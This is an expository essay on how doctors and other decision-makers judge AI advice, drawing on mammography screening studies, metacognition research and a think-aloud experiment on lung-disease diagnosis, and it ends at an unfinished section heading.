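# Reflecting critically on AI advice: what it demands of the human decision-maker

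## Why AI advice has to be scrutinised

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Developers have built such systems for fields including clinical diagnosis, lending and the courts. This arrangement only makes sense if the person can at least sometimes tell good advice from bad. Psychologists and researchers in information systems and human-computer interaction study how people try to do this and where they go wrong.

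In breast cancer screening in Germany, a radiologist may judge a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) normal and then receive an alert that AI software rates the same images as highly suspicious. The software marks the suspicious region, and she must accept or reject the alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites who could choose whether to use this software. They saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, of which 204 led to a diagnosis of cancer that the screening would otherwise have missed and 873 led to none. They rejected the other 1,156, and nobody knew when the study was published whether they had been right to, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up. Radiologists therefore risk missing a cancer when they reject an alert,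 even though most of the alerts they accept are false alarms.

### The four cases

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, sort cases of AI advice by whether the person's initial assessment is correct and whether the advice is correct. The initial assessment is the judgment a person forms before resolving any conflict with the AI. Advice is confirming if it agrees with this assessment and disconfirming if it disagrees, regardless of whether either is correct.

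| | Initial assessment correct | Initial assessment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | The advice confirms. Keep the assessment. | The advice disconfirms. Change the assessment and accept the advice. |
| AI advice wrong | The advice disconfirms. Keep the assessment and reject the advice. | The advice confirms. Doubt both and look again. |

Jussupow and colleagues call the bottom right cell the worst case and name no desirable behaviour for it, because the decision-maker does not notice a problem. In principle, the right response is to reject both judgments, which in a yes-or-no diagnosis means giving an answer that neither the doctor nor the AI has proposed.

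Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Jussupow and colleagues cite an older study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on 33% to 48% of mammograms, and other work in which physicians often ignored the system altogether. A general policy of trusting advice reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, and a general policy of suspicion has the opposite effect.

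*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in a British study of past scans from about 45,600 women. Google's mammography AI replaced the second of the two usual readers, and pairs of specialists settled the contested cases. The AI recommended recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer. The specialists rejected 2,307 of those recalls and let 817 stand, though a human reader may also have recommended some of the 817, since one of the two centres reviewed every recall. The specialists also overruled the AI in 93 cases where it was right, but in 80 of these the cancer came to light only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. In 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded location, the AI had marked the wrong spot, and it is debatable whether rejecting a recall on that basis is a mistake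 in reasoning.

### What the person can see

The table has four cells, but the decision-maker can see only whether the advice agrees with her, which does little to settle who is right. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the AI in 90, figures that Jussupow and colleagues treat as typical of clinical practice. If the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent, both are right in 72 cases, only the AI is right in 18, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2.

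The doctor disagrees with the AI in 26 cases. If she always gives way, she is right 90 times, as often as the AI alone. To add anything, she has to pick out the 8 cases in which she was right, but the disagreement itself looks the same in all 26. A novice physician in Jussupow and colleagues' experiments described the problem as "who's right now, me or the tool?"

Agreement is much safer if the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, with only 2 errors in 74 cases. But that assumption is optimistic, because a blurred or unusual scan is likely to be hard for both. In the extreme, the doctor misjudges every case that the AI misjudges. Then 10 of their 90 agreements are errors, and no disagreement exposes a mistake by the AI.

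People seldom go back over an answer once the AI has agreed with it. In an experiment by Rosenbacke, medical professionals used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study. Rosenbacke calls this false confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which reports that result, tests for the same effect in 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction beside the image. When the prediction matched an expert's flawed first estimate, the expert's second estimate tended to lie closer to the prediction. Part of that link could arise without any influence from the AI, since a pathologist who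 gives the same estimate twice will land near a prediction that matches the first one. The experts' confidence also rose when the AI agreed with them, which is harder to explain without the AI's influence.

Laypeople show the pattern too. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people choose one of three diagnoses for a described patient and then hear a spoken AI recommendation, which the researchers had scripted to agree or disagree. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after disagreement but in only 1.2% after agreement. Agreement raised their confidence, while disagreement barely changed it. It is reasonable to feel surer when a decent source agrees, but people feel the same when both are wrong. The researchers scored no diagnosis as correct, so the experiment cannot show how often both were wrong.

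### Why the errors of learned systems are hard to foresee

A person could still cope with an AI's mistakes if they followed a pattern she could learn, as they often did in rule-based systems. Programmers wrote experts' knowledge into explicit rules, so a user could trace a conclusion back through the rules, and a gap in them produced the same mistake every time. A learned system derives its rules from data. Its developers often cannot read those rules, and its errors can come from unnoticed distortions in the training data. Jussupow and colleagues draw this comparison, but they grant that the line between the two kinds of system is often blurred. They also describe learned systems as more accurate.

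Google's mammography system shows where such errors can come from. Only 0.9% of its training images came from Siemens machines. Warren and colleagues found that screening with the AI caught slightly more cancers than two human readers on scans from Hologic machines, and fewer on scans from Siemens machines. The Siemens group included only 35 cancers, so chance may explain the difference. Warren and colleagues also cite evidence that a software upgrade by an X-ray manufacturer can change how well an unchanged AI performs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial installation of the same Google system at 12 sites, where the incoming scans differed enough from the earlier data that its threshold for flagging scans as suspicious needed resetting. A radiologist looking at a single scan cannot detect such problems, which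 analysts can find by comparing thousands of cases.

Higher accuracy makes scrutiny harder in one respect. In an earlier British study, traditional computer-aided detection software put an average of 1.59 false marks on each case, so its users got daily practice in dismissing them. Google's system puts an average of 0.12 on each healthy case. Jussupow and colleagues note from research on automation that people who work with a system that is nearly always right tend to lose their vigilance and then miss the occasional error.

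### Advice and delegation

Everything so far concerns advice, where the person sees the AI's answer to the case in hand. Delegation means handing a case to the AI without seeing its answer first. The two can be compared using the German screening data, because the software also tagged as "normal" the 56.7% of scans that it rated clearly unsuspicious. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read those scans, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in screening without AI (it was 17.6% higher in actual use), and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. In actual use, radiologists who had the software recalled 1,905 women with tagged scans and found 20 cancers among them.

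Those figures make a decent case for delegating, though a patient among the 20 would disagree. Deciding to delegate differs from judging advice because it is done in advance, for a whole class of cases, based on what the AI usually gets right. A person who receives advice has to judge each answer separately, but they also have more information, since they can compare the answer with the scan and may notice that it looks odd.

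In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgment, even though the algorithm did better on average, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that these results cannot show whether people use advice selectively, because participants decided only once whether to delegate and did not learn how that decision turned out. In later experiments with many decisions, people adjusted how much they relied on the AI according to their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy. In one of these studies, they came close to the best possible strategy.

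Steyvers and Kumar conclude that a person needs a good mental model of the AI, or beliefs about what it can and cannot do, and that people build a richer model when they learn the results of relying on the AI. Laboratory participants can learn these results within minutes, but a radiologist who rejects an alert may wait years to find out whether that was the right decision.

### The duty of human oversight in EU law

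Institutions rely on this scrutiny because it lets them use imperfect systems while a person stays responsible for the outcome. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that choice. Article 14 does not also warn about underreliance. The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December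 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which would normally include diagnostic software.

### Quick and slow reasoning

A radiologist who is aware of a bias still does not know which of the day's scans deserves a second look. In the German programme about 6 women in 1,000 had cancer, and she reads hundreds of scans a week, so she cannot examine every piece of advice at length.

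Jussupow and colleagues describe the choice she faces using the standard distinction between heuristic and systematic reasoning. Heuristic reasoning is quick and automatic, and relies on mental shortcuts that skip the details, such as "The software is usually right" or "I have been doing this for twenty years". Either shortcut lets her settle any disagreement with the software without looking at the scan. Systematic reasoning is the slow, deliberate and effortful processing of the advice and the evidence for and against it.

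The German reading times loosely fit this picture. The median was 16 seconds for scans the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for scans without a tag and 99 seconds for those it rated highly suspicious. Easy scans take less time anyway, so the tag does not explain the whole difference. But Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may put automation bias to good use by making radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women. Relying on the tag as a shortcut is not an error when the advice is sound. Time pressure changes which shortcut people take. With a timer running, the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on the AI in general, and whether it matched their earlier estimate mattered less.

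So the skill is switching from quick to slow reasoning at the right moments. Something has to prompt that switch, and disagreement with the AI can do it. When the AI agrees, the person has to sense for herself that her reasoning was shaky. This depends on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

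## Nelson and Narens' model of monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, set out the framework that psychologists of metacognition still use. They developed it partly to explain how people can judge whether something is in their memory without being able to retrieve it. For example, someone who cannot recall the capital of Finland can predict, better than chance, whether she would recognise the answer in a list.

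### Two levels and two flows of information

The framework has three principles. First, thinking takes place on at least two levels. The object level carries out the task itself, such as reading a scan or recalling a fact, and the meta-level steers that work. Second, the meta-level contains a model of how the work at the object level is going, because it needs some representation of the current state to steer the work towards a goal. Third, information flows between the levels in both directions, which Nelson and Narens compare to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Monitoring, the listening end, updates the model with information from the object level. Through control, the speaking end, the meta-level starts, continues, changes or ends a line of thought at the object level.

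A radiologist's search of a mammogram for lumps belongs to the object level. Her sense that she rushed one corner of the image is monitoring, and going back to that corner is control. Control alone gives no information about the object level, so it needs monitoring to guide it. The relation between the levels is asymmetric, because the object level has no model of the meta-level.

Nelson and Narens' method allows for the possibility that monitoring is wrong. They treat people's reports about their own minds the way a specialist in optics treats a telescope, studying it to find out what it distorts, rather than taking whatever it shows as a true picture, as early astronomers did. They add that the distortions have consequences, since people act on what they believe about their own thinking whether or not it is true.

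### A student decides when to stop

Their main example is a student preparing for an exam. Suppose she has a list of foreign words to learn.

1. She settles how well she needs to know each word. This target is her "norm of study", and it includes a margin for what she expects to forget before the exam.
2. She guesses which words will be hard and plans her time accordingly.
3. She studies a word and then predicts whether she will recall it in the exam. This prediction is a judgment of learning.
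4. She compares the judgment with the target. If it reaches the target, she stops and takes the next word. If it falls short, she gives the word more time, perhaps with a different method, and judges again.

Nothing in this loop checks whether she knows the word. In a 1988 experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall everything on the test, but the students recalled 49%. One reason may be that a word someone has just studied is still in short-term memory, so it comes to mind easily and seems learned even if they will have forgotten it by next week. Nelson and Narens had early results suggesting that people predict their recall better if they wait a little before judging, and Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi report in *Metacognition* that a later meta-analysis confirmed this.

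The 49% is not a pure measure of bad monitoring, though. Students could study each item only once. Some may also have got bored, and Nelson and Narens concede that the role of motivation still needed exploring.

An experiment by Metcalfe and Finn, which Fiedler and colleagues describe, better isolates the effect of the judgment on what people choose to study. Learners saw half of a set of word pairs once and the other half three times, then took a test. In the next round the researchers swapped the numbers, so that every pair had now appeared four times, and learners recalled both halves equally well. But they still felt less sure of the pairs they had seen only once in the first round, presumably because they remembered doing badly on them, and that judgment led them to choose those pairs for further study.

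Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Ackerman and Goldsmith found that people studying texts on a screen believed they were learning faster than people studying on paper. They were learning at the same rate, so they stopped too early and got lower scores. Their control followed the model, since they stopped once they felt they knew enough, but that feeling was wrong. Similarly, a radiologist who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to keep looking when the AI agrees with her.

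Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argue that the rule of studying until the target is reached cannot account for newer data, and propose instead that learners favour material just beyond what they already know. Fiedler and colleagues also report that people often give up early on extremely hard items, even when they admit they have not learned them. That can be sensible for a student with one evening to learn sixty word pairs, who can learn more by moving on to other pairs. But it would be a worrying habit in a doctor, whose hardest cases are often the ones that most need the time. Critics and defenders of the rule agree that judgments of learning guide effort, but disagree about how.

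### From memory to reasoning

Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the framework from memory to reasoning and problem solving, which are closer to diagnosing a patient than memorising a list is. They compare monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and switches the furnace on or off. In their version, a sense of certainty or uncertainty accompanies reasoning from start to finish and affects what the person does next at each point.

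Their example is an engineer designing a bridge. She judges that she can solve the problem, so she starts. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she looks for a better one. The next is an improvement, but something about it bothers her, and she realises that it will exceed the budget. Prompted by that feeling of error, she asks a colleague about other materials. She stops once she is confident enough.

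For someone receiving advice, the most important of these signals is what Ackerman and Thompson call the Feeling of Rightness, which comes with the first answer. Researchers study it by asking people for the first answer that comes to mind, then for a rating of how right it feels, and then for a final answer with as much time as they like. The less right the first answer feels, the longer people spend rethinking it and the more often they change it.

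A well-known puzzle shows how this goes wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Most people could work out the right answer, 5 cents, but Ackerman and Thompson suggest that "10 cents" often feels right enough for them to move on.

People base the feeling on cues, usually without noticing, rather than on any direct view of whether the answer is correct. One cue is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes. In an experiment by Topolinski and Reber, people saw a problem and then a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions more often when these appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were right. Another cue is familiarity. People feel more confident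 about logic problems on familiar subjects than about abstract ones, even though the familiar ones can be harder because background knowledge interferes with the logic.

These cues are often useful. Easy problems tend to produce quick answers, and problems that suggest two conflicting answers are harder and also lower people's confidence. Ackerman sums up the field in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* as "monitoring drives control", so control is only as good as the cues.

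Topolinski and Reber's task resembles AI advice more than most because participants were given an answer and only had to accept or reject it. A difference of a tenth of a second was enough to shift their judgments. An AI's answer can also arrive quickly and be easy to read, which could plausibly make it feel more correct than it is. But the experiment did not involve AI, and differences of milliseconds may not matter to someone who spends a minute on a scan.

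People also use their confidence to decide when to stop searching. Ackerman found that people start with a high standard and lower it over time, until some give answers they are only 20% confident in, even when they could have said "I don't know". People also collect more information than they need, sometimes paying for it when it is useless. Ackerman and Thompson suggest that this happens because people aim for a certain level of confidence, and more information raises confidence whether or not it helps. An AI's agreement may have the same effect. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists became more confident when the AI matched their estimates, although a match is weak evidence if both tend to misjudge the same images.

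The evidence gives only limited support for encouraging people to rethink more. In many experiments, people do not change their answers when they reconsider, so correct final answers were usually correct from the start. A prompt to think again gives people a chance to find a mistake but does not ensure that they will.

### Advice that people know to be worthless

In the examples so far, people go wrong because they do not notice the problem. They may also notice it and still go wrong, which is more troubling. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues (2019) asked people to estimate health risks, such as the probability that a person addicted to drugs has HIV, with advice from one or two experts. Participants read how each expert had drawn the sample behind the advice. Some samples were valid and others were seriously biased.

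A common bias of this kind is to include far too many cases of a rare condition in a sample. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people with HIV are addicted to drugs, and 3% of people without it. An expert who recruits 100 people with HIV and 100 without will find 33 addicted people, 30 of whom have HIV, and may report that an addicted person has a 91% risk of having HIV. But if only one person in 1,000 has HIV, a population of 100,000 contains 30 addicted people with the virus and about 3,000 without it, so the true risk is about 1%.

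Participants' estimates moved strongly towards the advice in either case. This effect persisted when the researchers showed them valid and invalid advice side by side, when participants believed the advice was invalid, and even after the researchers fully explained what was wrong with it. Advice from laypeople influenced participants about as much as advice from experts, and the effect did not depend on how good participants were with numbers.

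Fiedler calls this metacognitive myopia. People attend closely to the information in front of them and neglect whether it deserves attention. In another study, people watched television reports of the day's winning stocks and then judged how well various stocks had done. Some wins appeared in more than one programme, and participants rated those stocks too highly, even though they understood that two programmes on the same day carry the same news and the researchers had warned them not to let the repetition mislead them.

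Later work suggests how this happens. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking and implicit directed forgetting*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter had 159 people estimate the cost of building a house from two firms' price quotations, some of them invalid. Participants tried to take in the invalid figures and correct for them afterwards, when they should have ignored them. *Dyadic judgments based on conflicting samples* (Fiedler, Krüger and colleagues, 2020) found that pairs of judges also fail to disregard invalid information.

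In Nelson and Narens' terms, the students who recalled 49% probably had a monitoring problem, whereas people who use advice they believe is invalid have a control problem, because their correct assessment of the advice does not stop them from using it. If the same holds for AI, telling a radiologist that her software performs badly on a certain type of scan may not stop her estimate from drifting towards the software's rating.

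These results should be generalised cautiously, because the advisers in the experiments were human and participants probably had few firm views of their own about the health risks, unlike a radiologist who has looked at the scan. Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the usual finding in research on advice, that people give too little weight to other people's independent opinions. Doctors who ignore diagnostic software, as some did in the work that Jussupow and colleagues cite, do not look myopic in this sense. Both faults occur, and which one a person shows may well depend on how much she thinks she already knows.

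### Does judging an AI count as metacognition?

Someone who receives AI advice has to assess how well her own reasoning is going (self-monitoring) and how well the AI has done the task (system-monitoring). Jussupow and colleagues found physicians doing both, and they treat both as metacognition. Self-monitoring is plainly metacognition, but system-monitoring is a less clear case, because Nelson and Narens describe a mind monitoring itself, and nobody can introspect on the workings of an AI.

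Nelson and Narens contrast their model with arrangements that lack part of it. One is like a spy, who has information about a system but no control over it. Another is like two department chairmen who tell each other about their departments, but neither is the meta-level of the other.

A radiologist and her software do not fit either description exactly. They are not equals like the chairmen, because she has some idea of what the software does well and it has no model of her. But she is worse informed than a good spy, because she sees the software's rating without seeing the process that produced it. She also cannot change how it reads a scan, though she can control how she uses the rating.

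One argument for calling system-monitoring an ordinary judgment of a source is that metacognition is defined as concerning one's own thinking. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describes people observing themselves as they think. Even a questionnaire for people who think with the help of chatbots, *Measuring human metacognition in GPT-assisted cognition* (2026), defines metacognition as knowledge and management of one's own cognitive processes. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, distinguish confidence about outside events, such as whether Manchester United will win the league, from confidence about one's own judgment. "The software is probably right about this scan" looks like a belief about an outside event. They add that people judging themselves can use private cues, such as how easily the answer came, which they lack when judging somebody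 else.

The psychologist John Flavell, who helped found the study of metacognition in the 1970s, defined metacognitive knowledge to include beliefs about "yourself and other people as cognitive processors". This definition could easily be extended to include beliefs about machines. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi argue that metacognition has to check the validity of external information as well as regulate internal processes. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) describe it as having functions between people as well as within one person.

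Schwarz (2015), in *Metacognition*, makes perhaps the best argument for the broad view. He treats people who judge whether information is trustworthy and relevant as evaluating their own thoughts. Once a radiologist has read the alert, "this region looks malignant" is a thought in her own head, so deciding how much weight to give it is a decision about her own thinking. But this argument seems to include too much, because doubting a bathroom scale would also count as metacognition.

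Experiments can at least show whether the two kinds of judgment differ in practice. In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020) played pairs of tones to people, who picked the higher one and rated their confidence. A partner watched and guessed that confidence. The researchers measured how well each set of ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among 48 participants, people judging their own answers scored 0.60. Observers who heard the tones did about as well, at 0.59, while observers who could not hear them scored 0.53.

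So people can judge someone else as accurately as they judge themselves, provided they have the evidence too. Observers who heard the tones may partly have done the task themselves and used their own uncertainty as a guide. A radiologist can do the same because she has the scan. But observers also relied on how long their partner took to answer, and a radiologist looking at a finished AI rating on a screen doesn't have that cue.

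Nelson and Narens found that people have a modest advantage in predicting what they themselves will recognise. In their experiments, a person who had failed to answer 15 general-knowledge questions ranked them by how likely she was to recognise each answer. An observer who had watched her try and a judge who had seen only the questions also ranked them by how likely she was to recognise each answer. Her predictions were more accurate than the judge's. The observer's accuracy fell in between and was not statistically clearly different from either. The difference from the tone experiment makes sense, because two people hear much the same tones but only one of them remembers learning about Finland at school. An AI's training data is the counterpart to that schooling, and its users rarely know that data in any detail.

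It therefore seems best to split system-monitoring into two parts. The first is estimating how reliable the AI is on a given case. Here the person is judging a source, and she lacks the inside access that monitoring has in Nelson and Narens' model. The second is deciding how much that estimate should change her own diagnosis and whether to keep thinking, which is metacognitive control in the full sense. The distinction matters in practice because teaching someone to notice her own doubts may not improve her knowledge of the AI, and that knowledge helps only if she acts on it.

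Lacking inside information may also matter less than it appears to. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues compared ways of predicting which forgotten answers a person would later recognise, using a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. Predictions based on people's own feelings of knowing scored 0.28, while predictions based on how many people in general could recall each answer scored 0.38. In a further experiment in the same laboratory, people who saw those general figures while making their predictions scored 0.58, against 0.40 for people who did not. A record of which questions people usually get wrong predicted better than introspection did, and developers and hospitals can compile a similar record for an AI.

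## How physicians weighed correct and incorrect AI advice

A physician who knows how often an AI errs still has to judge whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Jussupow and colleagues studied how physicians do this by having them think aloud while they diagnosed lung disease with advice from an AI. The researchers wrote the advice themselves so they could control when it was wrong.

### The experiment

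The disease was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which doctors usually diagnose with breathing tests. Participants looked at a CT scan of the lungs and a table of values, such as lung volume and density, that a real machine-learning system had predicted from the scan. They also read one line of advice, either "COPD" or "NO COPD".

The main group was 47 novices: 26 medical students and 21 physicians with up to a year of clinical experience. Each diagnosed two real patients with COPD and one healthy person. A radiologist and a lung specialist had picked cases in which the diagnosis was clear. For the first patient, participants saw only the scan. For the other two they also saw the table and the advice, which was correct for one patient and wrong for the other, in random order. The scan and the table pointed to the right diagnosis every time, so anyone who checked the advice against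 them could catch the mistake. But participants had heard in an introductory video that the AI was right 90% of the time, and none of them doubted that the advice came from an AI.

Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists, who had nine years of experience on average, and 21 more novices. Eight of the radiologists and all 21 novices saw the advice only after the scan and the table.

| Correct diagnoses | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
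|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 novices in the main group | 76.6% | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| Medical students only | 80.8% | 87.0% | 45.8% |
| First-year physicians only | 71.4% | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Radiologists | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The novices' figures exclude eight trials in which they did not notice the advice. Their drop from 76.6% to 54.5% with wrong advice was statistically significant (p < 0.05), as was the gap between correct and wrong advice (p < 0.001). The rise to 90.5% with correct advice was significant only at the 10% level. For the first two comparisons, the paper reports chi-square values of 9.31 and 19.84. Recalculating from its own counts gives about 4.9 and 13.8, which are still significant at the same levels. A more basic problem is that the tests assume different people in each condition, but the same novices took part in all three.

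The comparison with unaided diagnosis is not quite fair either, because the first patient came with only a scan. Some of the gain from correct advice may be due to the table. With wrong advice, novices did much worse than without the AI even though they had more evidence for the right diagnosis, so the comparison understates the harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar imbalance in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain.

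When the advice was wrong, 36 of 44 novices had the right diagnosis in their initial assessments but only 24 finished with it, so at least 12 gave up a correct answer. When the advice was right, 8 of 42 novices started with the wrong diagnosis, and at least 4 of them switched to the right one.

### From the transcripts to a model

Two researchers coded each new step in the participants' reasoning from the transcripts. Some remarks were about how well the participant was doing (self-monitoring) and others about how well the AI was doing (system-monitoring). Both kinds could be general or specific to the patient. "Even though I'm not an expert" is a general judgment of oneself, while a participant who could not see why one value in the table was 0% was checking her own reasoning about the case. Saying it would be "stupid not to believe" the system expresses a general belief about it, while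 a participant who guessed which value had led the AI to its diagnosis was checking this piece of advice.

Participants acted on these judgments by reviewing the data again, deliberately leaving some of it out, or saying that they would like an expert's help.

Jussupow and colleagues arranged these steps into a process model. A physician forms an initial assessment and notices whether the advice agrees with it. If it does, she usually stops there. If it doesn't, she weighs her general belief in her own ability against that in the system's, which the researchers call the belief conflict. If one belief is much stronger, she settles on a diagnosis at once. Otherwise she enters the validation conflict, in which she checks the diagnoses against the data. The researchers found five patterns, one for agreement and four for disagreement, and some of these have two forms.

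### When the AI agrees

In the confirmation pattern, a physician keeps her initial assessment after a brief look at the data. How she formed that assessment matters a great deal. In an example of data-based confirmation, Participant 11 looked at the scan, noted how dark the tissue was, went through the values and concluded that the patient had COPD, as the AI had advised. The AI's agreement raised his confidence, but he based the diagnosis on his own reading.

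Participant 31 started from the AI's answer, an incorrect diagnosis of COPD for a healthy patient. The participant saw that the base of the lungs looked fairly normal and that there was much less damaged tissue than in the previous patient, but still concluded that this was COPD, only less acute. Earlier, the participant had attributed the diagnosis to the AI, saying "the system made the decision". In AI-based confirmation like this, the advice cannot conflict with the person's own assessment because the person has not made one.

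Clinicians seem to divide similarly in practice. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a 2025 review of interview and observation studies, distinguishes using an AI as a starting point from using it to check a decision.

AI-based confirmation was probably not common in the experiment, though. About 19% of novices began with a wrong diagnosis when the advice was correct, and about 18% when it was wrong. If many had taken their initial diagnosis from the AI, more should have begun with a wrong one when the advice was wrong. Jussupow and colleagues saw AI-based confirmation mostly in medical students and never in the radiologists.

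### The belief conflict

In the second pattern, which Jussupow and colleagues call belief conformity, people settle a disagreement by belief alone, without going back to the scan. Belief conformity has two forms, which lead to opposite decisions.

Some physicians ignored the AI's advice. Participant 12 noted that it recommended NO COPD but said, "I'd still say it is COPD", without giving a reason. Ignoring the AI protects physicians from wrong advice but also prevents them from benefiting from correct advice. Few novices did this when the advice appeared together with the other data. It was much more common when the advice came last, and among radiologists.

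Novices were more likely to favour the AI. Participant 20 had looked at four pieces of data and correctly concluded that the patient had COPD when she noticed that the AI disagreed. She questioned both the tool's accuracy and her own, and described herself as a nonexpert. She said that in a clinic she would ask an expert, but since she had to answer, she chose NO COPD. She later said she trusted the system because of the huge database behind it. People who favoured the AI had the lowest average confidence of any group, 1.81 compared with 3.47 for data-based confirmation, and half of them wanted an expert's opinion.

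Given what she had been told, Participant 20 made a reasonable bet that the AI was right. In the earlier example of a doctor and a more accurate AI, the AI was right in 18 of their 26 disagreements. In the experiment, it was wrong in 36 of 44 disagreements because the researchers had made half the advice false. She can still fairly be faulted for relying on the bet alone when the scan and the table were in front of her.

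### The validation conflict

If physicians can't decide between the two beliefs, they return to the data. They may still err, because what they find depends on which diagnosis they set out to check.

In self-justification, the third pattern, a physician tends to look again at the findings that led to her initial assessment and give little thought to what might support the AI's diagnosis. Many physicians who did this were right, since most had started out right. But they often felt unsure afterwards, with an average confidence of 2.13.

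In the fourth pattern, system-justification, physicians check the AI's answer but not their own. One form is supporting the AI. In another trial, Participant 11, who had earlier read a scan methodically, saw several signs of COPD, but the AI then told him there was none. He noticed that one value was higher than in a healthy person, but suggested that the patient might just have emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can be a symptom of COPD. He settled on emphysema, which fitted both the signs he had seen and the AI's advice. In practice, the patient might have gone without treatment for COPD.

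The other form is explaining away. Participant 17 thought a lung density of −635 in the table did not fit the other values and concluded that it had caused the AI's error. Participant 22 thought the software had displayed the scan incorrectly. Both had found a reason to reject wrong advice, but the value and the scan were both correct. They could have dismissed correct advice in the same way. People who explained the advice away were the most satisfied, and their confidence was high, at 3.34.

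Participant 18 shows the fifth pattern, active consideration. She had worked through the table and decided on COPD before she took in the AI's advice, which was NO COPD. She disagreed, and said she had deliberately made her diagnosis without looking at the advice. She then acknowledged that the air pockets in the lungs were less striking than in the previous patient, which supported the AI's advice. She went over the scan again from top to bottom, admitted that the AI had confused her a little, and kept her diagnosis.

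### Why checking both sides matters

The patterns that follow disagreement lead to different results depending on who is right.

| Pattern | What the person examines | If she is right and the AI is wrong | If she is wrong and the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | No further data | Right | Wrong |
| Favouring the AI | No further data | Wrong | Right |
| Self-justification | Data behind her own diagnosis | Usually right | Usually wrong |
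| Supporting the AI | Data that fit the AI's diagnosis | Wrong | Right |
| Explaining away | Data that might have misled the AI | Right | Wrong |
| Active consideration | Data for and against both diagnoses | Usually right | Usually right |

Every pattern except active consideration works in only one of the two situations, and the physician does not know which one she is in. If she has misread a scan, going back over the same findings is likely to mislead her again. If the AI has misread it, she will often find signs that support the AI when she looks for them, because few scans are perfectly clear. Active consideration can work in both situations because she decides based on the data rather than the side she started on.

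Weighing the AI's diagnosis against her own demands a lot of a physician. She has to remember her own diagnosis and the findings behind it, work out which findings could support the AI's diagnosis, and accept that either diagnosis might be wrong. She then has to look at the scan again without letting either one determine what she notices. It helps to set the advice aside for a while, as Participant 18 did. Jussupow and colleagues call this inference control, which means deliberately choosing which information to use and when.

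It also takes medical knowledge, because nobody can look for evidence of COPD without knowing its signs. That may be why the students without clinical experience rarely reasoned this way. Even physicians who can may seldom do so unprompted. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), only 7 of the 158 people who commented on the AI's role wrote that it had made them think harder about a patient or reassess the case.

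A physician's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether she has checked properly, because finding an explanation for a disagreement is reassuring whether or not the explanation is true. People who engaged in active consideration had an average confidence of 3.30, almost the same as the 3.34 of those who had invented a fault in the AI's data.

Active consideration may be less reliable than it looks here. The scan and the table always supported the right diagnosis, so anyone who reread them with an open mind had a good chance of finding it. An equally careful physician might learn nothing from a second look at a blurred scan. The coding may also exaggerate how reliable active consideration is. Participant 18 spent much of her second look on a scan she had already read. If she had been wrong, a coder might have described the same behaviour as self-justification.

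### What the novices would gain from a better AI

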